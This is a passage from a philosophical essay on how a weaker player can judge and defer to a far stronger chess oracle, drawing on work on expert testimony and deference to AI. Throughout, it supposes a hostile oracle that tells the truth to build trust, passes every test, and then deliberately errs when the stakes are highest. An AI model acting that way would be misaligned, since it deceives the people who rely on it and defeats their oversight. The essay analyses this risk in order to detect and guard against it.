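If a hostile oracle lies in the first round, the advisee loses 1, stops listening, and guesses in the second round, which brings 0 on average. If the oracle tells the truth first and lies second, the advisee wins 1 and then loses 10, for a total of −9. A hostile oracle therefore tells the truth in the first round. This gives the advisee no information about the oracle's goal, because a friendly oracle would have given the same answer. The advisee still puts the chance that the oracle is friendly at 0.6, which is high enough to justify following the second answer, and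 so loses 10 four times out of ten.

If both stakes are 1, a hostile oracle would lie at once, because that would leave the advisee with −1, while waiting to lie until the second piece of advice would leave it with 0. The oracle would wait only if the second stake were more than twice the first.

A less trusted oracle must earn trust before it can exploit it. Suppose the probability that the oracle is friendly is only 0.3. The advisee would not follow the second answer unless the first had raised this probability, and a true first answer can raise it only if hostile oracles sometimes lie in the first round. In equilibrium, a hostile oracle tells the truth in the first round with probability 3/7. A true answer then raises the probability that the oracle is friendly to exactly 1/2, and the advisee follows the second answer with probability 1/5.

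Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes how an adviser with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it, both in Sobel's model and in a later version by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque. In the later version, even an honest adviser can be mistaken. As Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise these models, the adviser typically builds trust before exploiting it, and exploitation destroys trust from then on. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, found a similar structure in international conflict. A government that uses a double agent or a cracked code to surprise an enemy usually risks exposing it, so Axelrod treats deciding when to use it as the central problem.

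An advisee who controls the stakes can use this against a hostile oracle. In the example with p = 0.6, if each stake is less than double the one before, the oracle never gains by waiting to lie, however many rounds there are. It therefore lies in the first round, when the stake is smallest. The worst schedule is a sudden jump from low stakes to very high ones, because it gives a hostile oracle a strong reason to tell the truth until the jump.

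Growing stakes serve a different purpose in other models. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) considers an honest adviser and a listener who may be secretly biased. If the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and moves to bigger ones. A larger conflict calls for a smaller start and faster growth. This schedule keeps a biased listener undecided between behaving well and revealing its bias, because the adviser would rather keep talking to a biased listener than expose it and have to stop. An advisee who fears a hostile oracle wants instead to expose it while risking as little as possible.

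In all of these reputation models, the deceived party learns after each round what happened. A beginner usually can't do this in the middle of a chess game, because a bad suggestion may do its damage ten moves later, and the beginner may blame a different move or the opponent's skill. The beginner gets a clear result only when the game ends, so one round is a whole game. A long run of wins would be good evidence that the oracle plays well, but a hostile oracle waiting for a more important game would produce the same run.

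Sobel's model and its successor assume that a good adviser always tells the truth, but in Morris's model even a good adviser can be tempted to lie. The good adviser shares the listener's goals, while the bad one pushes in the same direction whatever the facts. Suppose the advisee must choose between a quiet move and a queen sacrifice, and thinks each equally likely to be right. There is an even chance that the oracle is unbiased and judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an even chance that it enjoys excitement and always recommends the sacrifice. If this is their last exchange, a recommendation to sacrifice raises the chance that the sacrifice is right only from 0.50 to 0.63, because a biased oracle would recommend it anyway. A recommendation of the quiet move lowers that chance to 0.10, because only an unbiased oracle would make it.

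If more decisions will follow, recommending the sacrifice damages the oracle's reputation even when the sacrifice wins. An unbiased oracle that wants the advisee to listen later may therefore suggest the quiet move even though it knows the sacrifice is better. Morris shows that if an unbiased adviser cares enough about future influence, its advice conveys no information. In an extreme case, an oracle and an advisee who both want to win could miss a winning queen sacrifice because the oracle was afraid of seeming biased toward sacrifices. The advisee's scrutiny also has benefits, since it can reveal a biased adviser or make one behave better for a time. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on the numbers.

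## How a layperson can tell who knows

In Morris's model, the listener knows how often an unbiased adviser judges correctly. A beginner who consults a chess oracle may not know even that, and testing the oracle seems to require the knowledge the beginner lacks.

### Only a doctor can test a doctor

Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) contains an early version of this difficulty. Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what people know and do not know. Socrates asks whether someone with only this knowledge could expose a man who pretends to be a doctor. They might recognise that the man knew something. But to find out whether he knew medicine, they would have to question him about health and disease and judge whether his answers were true and his treatments right, which requires knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can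 tell a doctor from a quack, just as other craftsmen can judge only those who share their craft.

A grandmaster can test another player by looking at their moves, while a beginner learns very little from them. But when a grandmaster disagrees with an oracle that outplays every human, the oracle may have seen further or made a mistake, and the grandmaster cannot tell which from their own opinion of the move. Stronger judges have the same problem. The engines that scored Anand's winning 40th move as a blunder in 2010 would also have marked down any adviser who recommended it.

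Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that laypeople are not as helpless as this suggests. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject reliable enough to test the experts against, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that such a person's trust is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reason to believe that the expert has good ones.

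Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if novices can tell as well. A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric over time. His example is the claim that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone on the street in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is. "White can force checkmate within six moves" works the same way. A beginner cannot judge it now, but will recognise checkmate when it is on the board. Socrates considered only whether a layperson could judge what a doctor says and does, but a layperson can often also see whether the patient recovers.

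Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. To see how each works in chess, suppose two oracles recommend different moves to an advisee.

### Arguments, agreement and reputation

Goldman concedes that a novice can rarely judge an expert's premises, or how strongly they support the conclusion. But the novice can watch two experts argue. If one answers every point and the other answers none, Goldman thinks the novice may take this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. He puts less weight on speed and fluency, since coached witnesses can also be quick and fluent.

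His critics doubt that watching the argument helps. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to always outshine genuine experts, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Grundmann, in an essay also called *Experts*, describes a German television debate from January 2019 about whether nitrogen oxides are harmful at concentrations around the legal limit. The lung specialist Dieter Köhler was quick and appealed to common sense. He had argued that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers, who inhale vastly more, would die within months. His opponent, an epidemiologist, awkwardly cited numbers and studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, but viewers could have found out on Wikipedia that he had never done research on nitrogen oxides and that the overwhelming majority of scientific experts sided with the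 epidemiologist.

Arguments about chess moves are useful to the extent that they quickly lead to something concrete the advisee can check. If one oracle claims that the other's move loses the queen in two moves, the advisee can play out the moves and see. If it claims that the move weakens the dark squares, the advisee, like the television audience, can't easily check, and a hostile oracle could probably make up a fluent reason of this kind for almost any move.

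Asking more experts seems safer, but Goldman shows that it can add nothing. Let H be the claim that a certain move wins, and suppose that an expert X believes H. The strength of this evidence is a ratio, the probability that X would believe H if it were true divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that ratio by

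P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the ratio does not change. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time, provided Y is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. A guru and a thousand such followers therefore provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

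Suppose the advisee initially gives H a probability of one half. An engine labels 90 per cent of winning moves as winning, but also 10 per cent of the others. The table shows how much a second opinion should change the advisee's probability for H.

| Engines that call the move winning | Second engine's factor | Probability that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| One engine | – | 0.90 |
| The engine and an exact copy | 1 | 0.90 |
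| The engine and another trained on its games, which agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% when it is wrong | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Two equally good engines whose errors are independent | 9 | 0.99 |

A thousand phones running the same engine in the same way would leave the advisee's confidence at 0.90. Agreement among engines by different programmers is better evidence, but those engines may still share a weakness, as the ones that rated Anand's move as bad did.

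The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could treat experts as independent unless they had evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from the same third party. Levy adds that scientists have to rely on one another's results, so some dependence is healthy, and only someone who knows the field can say how much is too much. The problem is a little easier with engines, because an advisee can find out who wrote them and what they were trained on without knowing any chess. But if one unknown party supplied all the oracles, their agreement would be no evidence that any of them was friendly.

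Appraisals by third parties include academic degrees and other credentials, which Goldman regards as another form of agreement among experts. Levy objects that the novice must then decide which appraisers to trust. People with excellent credentials also appear on both sides of long-running disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, allied himself with campaigners who spread doubt about climate science. Grundmann adds that credentials mostly reflect past achievements. The virologist Peter Duesberg was already famous when he began to deny that a virus causes AIDS.

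A chess engine's rating is better evidence than a credential because it is calculated from the results of games, so it depends much less on anyone's opinion. The advisee still has to trust whoever reports the rating. The rating also measures how well the engine plays when it is trying to win, and a hostile oracle is not trying to help the advisee win.

The fourth source, interests and biases, can be very informative. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use this without knowing any pharmacology. Grundmann points out that a conflict of interest is a reason for distrust, but that an honest and impartial person may still know nothing about the subject.

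The advisee does not know a chess oracle's interests. Learning that the opponent had paid for one of the oracles would help the advisee more than hours of listening to the two argue about chess. But there may be no payments to reveal a program's goal, and the oracle's own account is not evidence of that goal, because a hostile oracle would also claim to be friendly.

### What a track record can prove

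Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. People who know nothing about cars can see that a mechanic's repair worked, and if the repairs keep working, they can infer that the mechanic knows something they do not. Luck is an implausible explanation when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine has chosen from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon chose among indefinitely many sequences of steps. Similarly, nobody beats a grandmaster by guessing forty moves in a row, and a beginner who knows only the rules can see who won.

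A community can learn from such results even if nobody labels the experts beforehand. *The emergent basis of expert trust* describes simulations based on a large set of human probability judgments, in which agents learned to defer to better performers by gradually giving more weight to peers who had outperformed them. The agents learned faster when they shared information about reputations.

An advisee could learn which of two advisers is better by having them play each other, and the larger the gap between them, the fewer games this should take. By the Elo formula, an adviser rated 100 points higher should score an average of 0.64 points per game, and one rated 300 points higher should score 0.85. One game is therefore fairly weak evidence when the gap is small. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* uses the example of "deca-chess", in which two people play ten games and whoever wins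 more of them wins the match. If there are no draws, an adviser with a 100-point advantage wins such a match 73 per cent of the time, ties 16 per cent and loses 11 per cent.

Single moves are much less informative than games. As a rough model, a game is 30 equally important contests, one per move, with independent luck in each. Over the whole game, the stronger side's advantage is 30 times what it is on one move, but the typical size of the luck grows only by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A gap of 300 points over a game therefore shrinks to 300 / 5.5, or about 55 points, on a single move.

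| Rating gap | Expected score, one game | Games needed | Expected score, one move | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | about 33 | 0.53 | about 1,000 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.58 | about 110 |

The "needed" columns show how many games or moves, without draws, it takes for the better adviser to come out ahead 95 per cent of the time. They make single moves look like a better test than they are, because the calculation assumes that the advisee can tell who won each one, but a beginner sees the winner only at the end of the game.

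Real moves also differ in importance. In most positions both advisers would suggest an adequate move, and they differ in how often they blunder. Suppose the weaker one blunders on one move in 50 and the stronger on one in 200. Over 40 moves, the weaker gets through without a blunder 45 per cent of the time and the stronger 82 per cent. But on a single randomly chosen move, the chance that exactly one of them blunders is only about one in 40. Otherwise, even a perfect judge would learn nothing from that move about which adviser was better.

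A tester can do better by choosing the positions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, has a chess test in which a model must find the best move in individual positions. The organisation used Stockfish at full strength to pick positions with a single best move that the player in the game had missed. A few hundred such positions should reveal far more than the same number of random ones. But this is a test by a fellow craftsman, as Socrates would have expected, because someone first had to know which positions were difficult and what the right answers were.

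Sometimes an advisee does have an answer key, such as an endgame table, and wants to know how far to trust an adviser that has passed every check. Let e be the share of questions that the adviser gets wrong. The chance that it answers n independent questions without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when e is small, ln(1 − e) is about −e. An adviser must therefore pass about 300 checks without a mistake before the advisee can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below 1 per cent. The confidence level means that an adviser with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would get through so many checks at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the error rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent, which would also depend on what the advisee believed before the test. If a single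 error turns up, the advisee needs about 4.7/e checks instead of 3/e.

An adviser that errs on one move in 100 is not good enough for chess, because it will get through a 40-move game without an error only two times in three. To play 95 games out of 100 without an error, it would need an error rate of about 0.13 per cent, and confirming that rate takes some 2,300 checks with no errors. A computer could easily check an engine against an endgame table in that many positions. But the result would apply only to positions like those in the test, and an engine that never errs with seven pieces on the board may still err with thirty.

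The calculation also assumes that the adviser is as likely to err on a question that matters as on a test question. That is reasonable for a program that makes mistakes by accident, but an adviser that chooses when to err can answer 3,000 test positions perfectly and then recommend a losing move in the game. Testing it on three million positions would not help, because the formula limits only the error rate under test, which such an adviser can keep at zero.

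Even an accurate average error rate would not protect the advisee from a hostile oracle. Suppose an oracle errs only once in 1,000 moves, or once in 25 games of 40 moves. An accidental error has a 1 in 25 chance of falling in the advisee's most important game, and even then it may do no harm. A hostile oracle would make its error in that game and make sure it lost the game.

The advisee could secretly choose one suggestion in ten to check before acting on it. An oracle that lies once in each of ten games would then go undetected only 35 per cent of the time, but one that lies only once, in the game that matters, would go undetected 90 per cent of the time. The method also requires the ability to check middlegame advice, which a beginner does not have.

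A track record is better evidence that an oracle is strong than that it is weak. An oracle that keeps beating grandmasters must be able to play at least that well, but one that loses may be losing on purpose.

### Whether the novice's problem can be solved

Levy argues that philosophers should give up on the novice's problem. He agrees that Goldman's five sources are the right things to look at and that people do look at them, but he objects that they only extend trust people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the experts those universities appoint, while someone who trusts other institutions will go by the credentials those institutions endorse. Both use the same method, and applying it more conscientiously will not correct the person who started by trusting the wrong institutions.

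To do more than this, Levy says, novices would have to make judgments they are not qualified to make. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts in one field judge questions in another, and they generally regard the results as unreliable. If a virologist is a poor judge of whether a lockdown does more good than harm, a novice can hardly be a better one. A novice who tries to work out whether a scientific consensus is independent enough, or whether a source of funding has distorted it, is also judging questions outside their expertise.

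Levy is not much more hopeful about track records. If a car's new brake pads work well, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In the disputes that worry philosophers, the experts disagree even about what happened. Researchers still have not settled how the recession of 2008 affected death rates, although deaths are among the easiest things to count. Levy thinks that when a record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. A dishonest side will also work to make the record hard to read.

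Levy would change novices' surroundings rather than teach them to choose better. He would make the signs of reliability match actual reliability, for example by giving more accurate news sources a wider reach. He compares this to how trade associations and stock exchanges arose when buyers and sellers could no longer rely on knowing one another personally.

Grundmann argues that laypeople can identify experts, but he gives up most of Goldman's list. He dismisses skill in debate, thinks little of credentials, and accepts track records only for fields that make predictions whose results laypeople can see. He relies mainly on agreement among experts, so laypeople first need a way to tell who counts as an expert. He proposes that they start with the members of the scientific community, because science at its best selects people through training, open competition and criticism, and then follow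 the view that most of the relevant scientists share. They should stop if they discover that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko.

Levy could reply that this also depends on trust, in this case trust in science, and Grundmann does say that laypeople must start from that trust. But Grundmann thinks they have a reason for it, because they can know something about how science chooses its members even if they can't judge its results. That seems right for people who have seen enough of science to know how it works. It offers little to the kind of person Levy has in mind, who has come to believe that the whole institution is corrupt.

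Others are more hopeful about what ordinary people can do. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, describe the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that anyone with internet access and basic research skills can tell whom to believe about climate change, for example by noticing which side avoids peer review. They also cite Hugo Mercier's review of the psychological evidence, which found that people do consider a source's past performance, its incentives and whether the majority agrees. These criteria are close to Goldman's list. But they caution that Goldman assumes a competent and unbiased novice, while real novices vary a great deal and often depart from that ideal in systematic ways. Johnny Brennan, who proposed that novices should examine their own reliability as well as the experts', described his optimism as "reserved". In a reply published by the Social Epistemology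 Review and Reply Collective, he agreed with two critics that it should be even more reserved.

Chess suggests that Levy overstates when he writes that all the criteria require deep knowledge of the field. A beginner can see who has been checkmated without trusting any institution, and a few dozen games are enough to show that one player is better than another. This is presumably why nobody still argues about whether engines play better than people, as Levy would predict for a record so easy to read. His point about the mechanic also applies to chess. If an oracle recommends a queen sacrifice and the advisee wins, the advisee knows that the sacrifice did not lose the game, but not that it was necessary or even good.

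Levy's pessimism is more persuasive when applied to the oracle's goal. A hostile oracle, like the dishonest party in a manufactured dispute, knows what evidence the advisee will look for and can supply it. Goldman would probably not object, because he claimed only that novices can check track records in some cases and called the ending of his own story "decidedly mixed".

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, thinks that indirect signs of expertise are useful for choosing an accountant or a carpenter but become less reliable as the stakes rise. He recommends building relationships with trusted experts in nearby fields, who can help a layperson judge how much trust is appropriate. A beginner at chess could ask a club player about a master, and the master about a grandmaster, but no human is close enough in skill to a far stronger oracle to assess it this way. Where no such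 expert is available, Watson says, the layperson may have to suspend judgment. A chess player who suspends judgment about the oracle must still move before time runs out, so they have to choose their own move and accept whatever chance they have of winning alone.

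## How much weight to give a superior mind

Suppose the advisee has concluded, from a track record or another of Goldman's five sources of evidence, that the oracle judges positions far better than they do. The oracle recommends a rook sacrifice, but the advisee thinks the move loses. Some philosophers think the advisee should give their own opinion of the move no weight, while others think it should still count for something, however little.

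### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski restates the best-known argument for giving one's own reasons no weight once a superior mind has reached a view, which she had set out in a book two years earlier. Nobody can show that their own mind is reliable without using it, so anyone who reasons has to trust it. Other people's minds are much like one's own, so consistency requires some trust in them too. Some of those people, as far as one can tell by thinking as carefully as possible, are more likely than oneself to reach the truth about a subject. Zagzebski calls such a person an authority. An authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces one's other reasons instead of adding to them. Philosophers call this view preemptionism.

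The last step is the controversial one. Zagzebski supports it with an argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He imagined someone who first makes up their own mind and then gives the authority's opinion some extra weight. This person makes mistakes only as often as the authority when they side with it, but as often as before when they overrule it, so they would do better to follow it every time.

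Suppose the oracle and the advisee each judge whether a position is won or drawn. The oracle is right 95 per cent of the time and the advisee 60 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 41 positions in 100, and the oracle will be right about 38 of those. If the advisee overrules the oracle in a random quarter of the disagreements, their accuracy falls from 95 per cent to about 86.

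Zagzebski also cites experiments, described in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, in which rats do better than people. A green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People predict green on about 75 per cent of trials, as if they could tell which ones. If they can't, they are right only about 62 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

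Replacing one's reasons does not mean forgetting them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that they are in a hurry, but does not weigh the hurry against the law. The authority does not have to be a person, so a chess oracle could qualify. Zagzebski thinks a GPS system can have authority over a driver, although trust between people adds something that a navigation system lacks.

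Arnon Keren, who accepts replacement, doubts that Raz's argument supports it. Raz's example, whether to sell shares, has only two options, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. A layperson who suspends judgment whenever they disagree with the expert gives up some true beliefs but avoids some false ones. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also recommend suspending judgment, and that one does best to follow that recommendation too. She concedes that someone who hates error more than they love truth might reasonably suspend judgment more often. This matters less for a chess player, who can suspend judgment about which move is best but still has to play one.

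### The expert as adviser

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, weighing what an expert says as evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, along with everything else they know. This is known as the total-evidence view. Lackey's model is the jury, which hears experts from both sides and has to reach its own verdict. If expert testimony replaced the jurors' reasons, there would be little point in having jurors.

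Lackey points out that Raz's argument, even if it works, shows only that one should always follow the authority. An advisee could do this without replacing their own reasons, by giving the oracle's opinion so much weight that it always outweighs them. The earlier example shows how small the difference between replacing and outweighing can be. Suppose won and drawn positions are equally common.

| | Confidence in the oracle's verdict, replacement view | Confidence in the oracle's verdict, total-evidence view |
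|---|---|---|
| The advisee had reached the same verdict | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| The advisee had reached the opposite verdict | 0.95 | 0.93 |

On both views the advisee accepts the oracle's verdict every time and is right 95 per cent of the time. The person in Raz's argument does worse because they weigh the evidence badly. Someone who weighed it correctly would need a much better reason than usual to overrule a much better judge.

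Lackey thinks people who have reason to believe an authority is wrong should use that reason, because following an authority except when one knows it is wrong must give better results than always following it. Zagzebski holds that in an extreme case, such as a doctor prescribing 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient should trust their belief that the dose is too high over their belief that the doctor is a good guide to their health. The doctor then stops being an authority for that patient, so the patient isn't overruling one. Lackey objects that the patient can only notice that the prescription is outrageous by comparing it with what they already know, and that this comparison is the weighing Zagzebski had ruled out.

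Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports Grundmann's reply that a layperson can reject an authority on grounds that do not depend on the subject matter, such as disagreement from other authorities or self-contradiction. A chess oracle would fail such a test if it recommended an illegal move, but not if it recommended a terrible-looking one. Grundmann's view seems to deserve some sympathy in chess, where a player's sense of what is outrageous is much less reliable than a patient's. A correct rook sacrifice can look as absurd to a beginner as being told to take 4,000 pills would to a patient.

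Lackey's other objections concern what happens when people choose the wrong authority. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge, after careful thought, that the group's leaders are the best guides to the truth. Jäger answers that such leaders never were authorities if an authority must really be better placed to know, but he admits that this doesn't help anyone who has been taken in. Lackey also warns that people who have long relied on an authority may have stopped gathering their own evidence, which leaves them with little to fall back on if they lose faith in it. A player who had obeyed an oracle for years would be in the same position if they discovered that it was hostile.

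The two sides also disagree about whether an expert has already taken the layperson's reasons into account. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed without knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. If the instructor had, defenders of replacement would say that weighing those reasons against the instructor's advice counts them twice.

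Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's belief together with a good reason of one's own supports a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. In symbols, if a is the fact that the authority believes p, and r is one's own reason, then

P(p | a and r) > P(p | a).

The inequality holds only if r still makes p more likely once a is known. That may well be true with a fallible instructor, but if the advisee knows for certain what a perfect oracle believes, P(p | a) is already 1 and no further reason can raise it.

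Lackey also expects more of an adviser than correct answers. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a brief word from a colleague who has seen the scans. The diagnosis is right, but the oncologist couldn't answer any questions about it. Lackey thinks an expert has to be able to explain, and that laypeople can choose between experts who disagree by asking which explains better or listens more carefully. This is good advice for choosing a teacher, but a hostile oracle could also explain well.

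### Deference as a rule about probabilities

Philosophers who work with probabilities can state complete deference exactly. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapting a term from Haim Gaifman's work of 1988, says that a person treats an adviser as an expert if, for every claim H in the relevant subject,

P(H | the adviser's probability for H is x) = x.

Here P is the person's own probability. If the forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain, so does a person who defers to them. The same rule can apply to one's own future opinions. A player who knew that an hour's analysis would leave them 90 per cent sure that a sacrifice is sound should be 90 per cent sure already, unless they expect to be drunk or to have forgotten something important by then.

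The rule needs changing if the person knows something that the adviser does not. In Elga's example, the forecaster gives rain a 5 per cent chance but doesn't know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should then adopt the probability that the forecaster would have given if told about the seeding:

P(H | the adviser has probability function P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is the listener's extra information. Elga calls an adviser treated in this way a guru. An advisee who knows that the opponent has a fever might treat a chess oracle as a guru. If the oracle puts the chance of winning at 30 per cent, the advisee should ask what it would say if it knew about the fever. They have information to add but no judgment to add, since they leave it to the oracle to decide what the fever implies.

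Elga thinks it is rarely right to treat anyone as an expert or a guru. A listener who hears a forecaster predict that it will rain eggplants should conclude that the forecaster has gone mad. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because the listener can never be quite certain that the adviser is perfect.

If the advisee could be certain that the adviser was a perfect oracle, their own view of a move would add nothing. A perfect oracle assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to "this move preserves the value of the position", and an advisee who treats it as an expert adopts that number whatever they think of the move. Zagzebski and Lackey would give this advisee the same practical advice.

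### When the oracle may be lying

Elga's formula is about what the adviser believes, but an advisee learns only what the oracle says. Zagzebski also distinguishes the authority of a person's belief from the authority of their testimony. A hostile oracle's beliefs would be an excellent authority, because an advisee who could read its mind would play perfectly, but its messages are worth much less.

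Suppose that the advisee thinks the oracle is 80 per cent likely to be honest. An honest oracle always names the best move, and a hostile one always names a bad move. The advisee is a reasonable player who dislikes 20 per cent of best moves and 70 per cent of bad ones. Before forming an opinion of the suggested move, the advisee should think it 80 per cent likely to be best. If they then dislike it, the probability that the oracle is honest becomes

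(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.16 / 0.30 ≈ 0.53.

If they like it, the probability rises to 0.64 / 0.70, or about 0.91. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Probability of honesty beforehand | After disliking the move | After liking the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

The advisee knows no more about chess in the third row than in the first. Their opinion is evidence about whether the oracle is reporting what it knows, even though it is useless for correcting a perfect oracle.

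In an example from Elga, two friends who are equally good judges watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. It would be absurd for one to conclude from the disagreement alone that the other is the worse judge, since either could have made the error. The advisee's reasoning is sound only because they dislike bad moves more often than good ones, and they need independent evidence of this, such as a test against an endgame table. An advisee who simply assumed that their dislikes were reliable would make a similar mistake.

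The update also affects what the advisee should play. Suppose the best move wins, a bad one loses, and the advisee's own choice scores 0.6 on average when they reject the advice. Always obeying scores 0.80, while obeying only when they like the move scores 0.64 + 0.30 × 0.6, or 0.82. If their own choice scored only 0.4, obeying selectively would score 0.76, so they should play even the moves they dislike.

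Defenders of replacement can accept all these numbers and say that until the advisee has settled whether the oracle is honest, its testimony has no authority to replace anything, and that the advisee is using their own opinion to decide whether to grant that authority. This resembles Zagzebski's answer about the 4,000 pills. But it is hard to reconcile with another of her conditions, which the review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls content-independence. Under this condition, if the authority had believed something different, one would have had just as much reason to believe that instead, whereas the advisee in the example trusts the oracle more if it names a move they like.

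The two views disagree about whether one may judge an adviser by its advice and whether trust should vary by degrees. On the total-evidence view, the advisee's own opinion matters a little when the oracle is 99 per cent likely to be honest and a great deal when it is 80 per cent likely. On a strict replacement view, the advisee decides whether the oracle is an authority and, if it is, follows it completely. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version of replacement, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. It would be natural to include serious doubt about the authority's honesty among them.

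The total-evidence view seems right about how an ideal advisee would reason. The best argument for replacement is that real advisees may reason badly. Suppose the advisee believes they dislike 20 per cent of best moves and 70 per cent of bad ones, but they actually dislike 45 per cent of best moves and 55 per cent of bad ones. Being selective would then score 0.44 + 0.47 × 0.6, or about 0.72, well below the 0.80 they would get by always obeying. A rule to always obey would protect this overconfident player from their own judgment, as Raz intended. Which policy is better in practice depends on how well people know the limits of their own skill.

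A hostile oracle can also choose which bad moves to recommend. If it picks ones that the advisee dislikes only 20 per cent of the time, disliking a move is no longer evidence about the oracle's honesty, and the probability of honesty stays at 0.80. If it recommends only bad moves that the advisee will like, a disliked move proves that the oracle is honest, and liking a move lowers the probability of honesty to 0.64 / 0.84, or about 0.76. An advisee who doesn't know how well the oracle can predict their tastes therefore doesn't know whether disliking a move should raise or lower their trust in it.

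### Experts, instruments and AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a rule of thumb for deferring to future machines. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones. This reason resembles Zagzebski's justification for trusting an authority, which also concerns beliefs. People who could only read a superintelligence's messages would also need reason to think that the messages matched its beliefs.

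In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks the same question about present systems, such as programs that detect cancer in medical images, and argues that some could count as authorities because they are more reliable than the people who consult them. Replacement then looks even more attractive than with human experts, since a program does not get tired and may have fewer conflicts of interest.

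But Lange thinks that the standard objections to replacement are also stronger for AI. A program with an excellent record may seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. A program that shapes what people read can make its own authority hard to question, and it may show no hesitation when it is wrong. A doctor who gives up their own reasons for a diagnosis in favour of an unexplained output is left with no medical reasons at all. (The complaint about missing explanations fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which will happily supply reasons, though these may not be what produced its answer.)

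Lange therefore proposes a version of the total-evidence view. The user should defer by default, but hold back or reconsider in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

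This is a sensible checklist for a medical program, but it would not catch a competent hostile oracle. Chess is within the oracle's area, its record may be spotless, no comparable authority may be available, and it has already considered everything the advisee knows about the position. When the advisee in the worked example disliked a move, none of the four conditions would be met, even though the chance that the oracle was honest had just fallen to 53 per cent. Lange addresses motives earlier, by adopting Jäger's definition, which requires an authority to be prepared to help the person who consults it. But the advisee doesn't know whether the oracle meets that definition.

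Lange's strongest practical point is that experts who always defer to a program may lose the ability to check it. He thinks that weighing its output against their own judgment would keep them in practice. In the chess example, suppose the advisee's judgment declined from disliking 20 per cent of an honest adviser's moves and 70 per cent of a dishonest one's to disliking 45 and 55 per cent. Disliking a move would then lower the probability that the adviser is honest only from 0.80 to 0.77, making the check almost worthless. Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities, though some carefully tested medical imaging programs come close.

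Other philosophers question the comparison with human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack however accurate their predictions are. A person who has properly mastered such a system can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A grandmaster working with an engine might be an example, but a beginner who copies the engine's moves presumably would not be.

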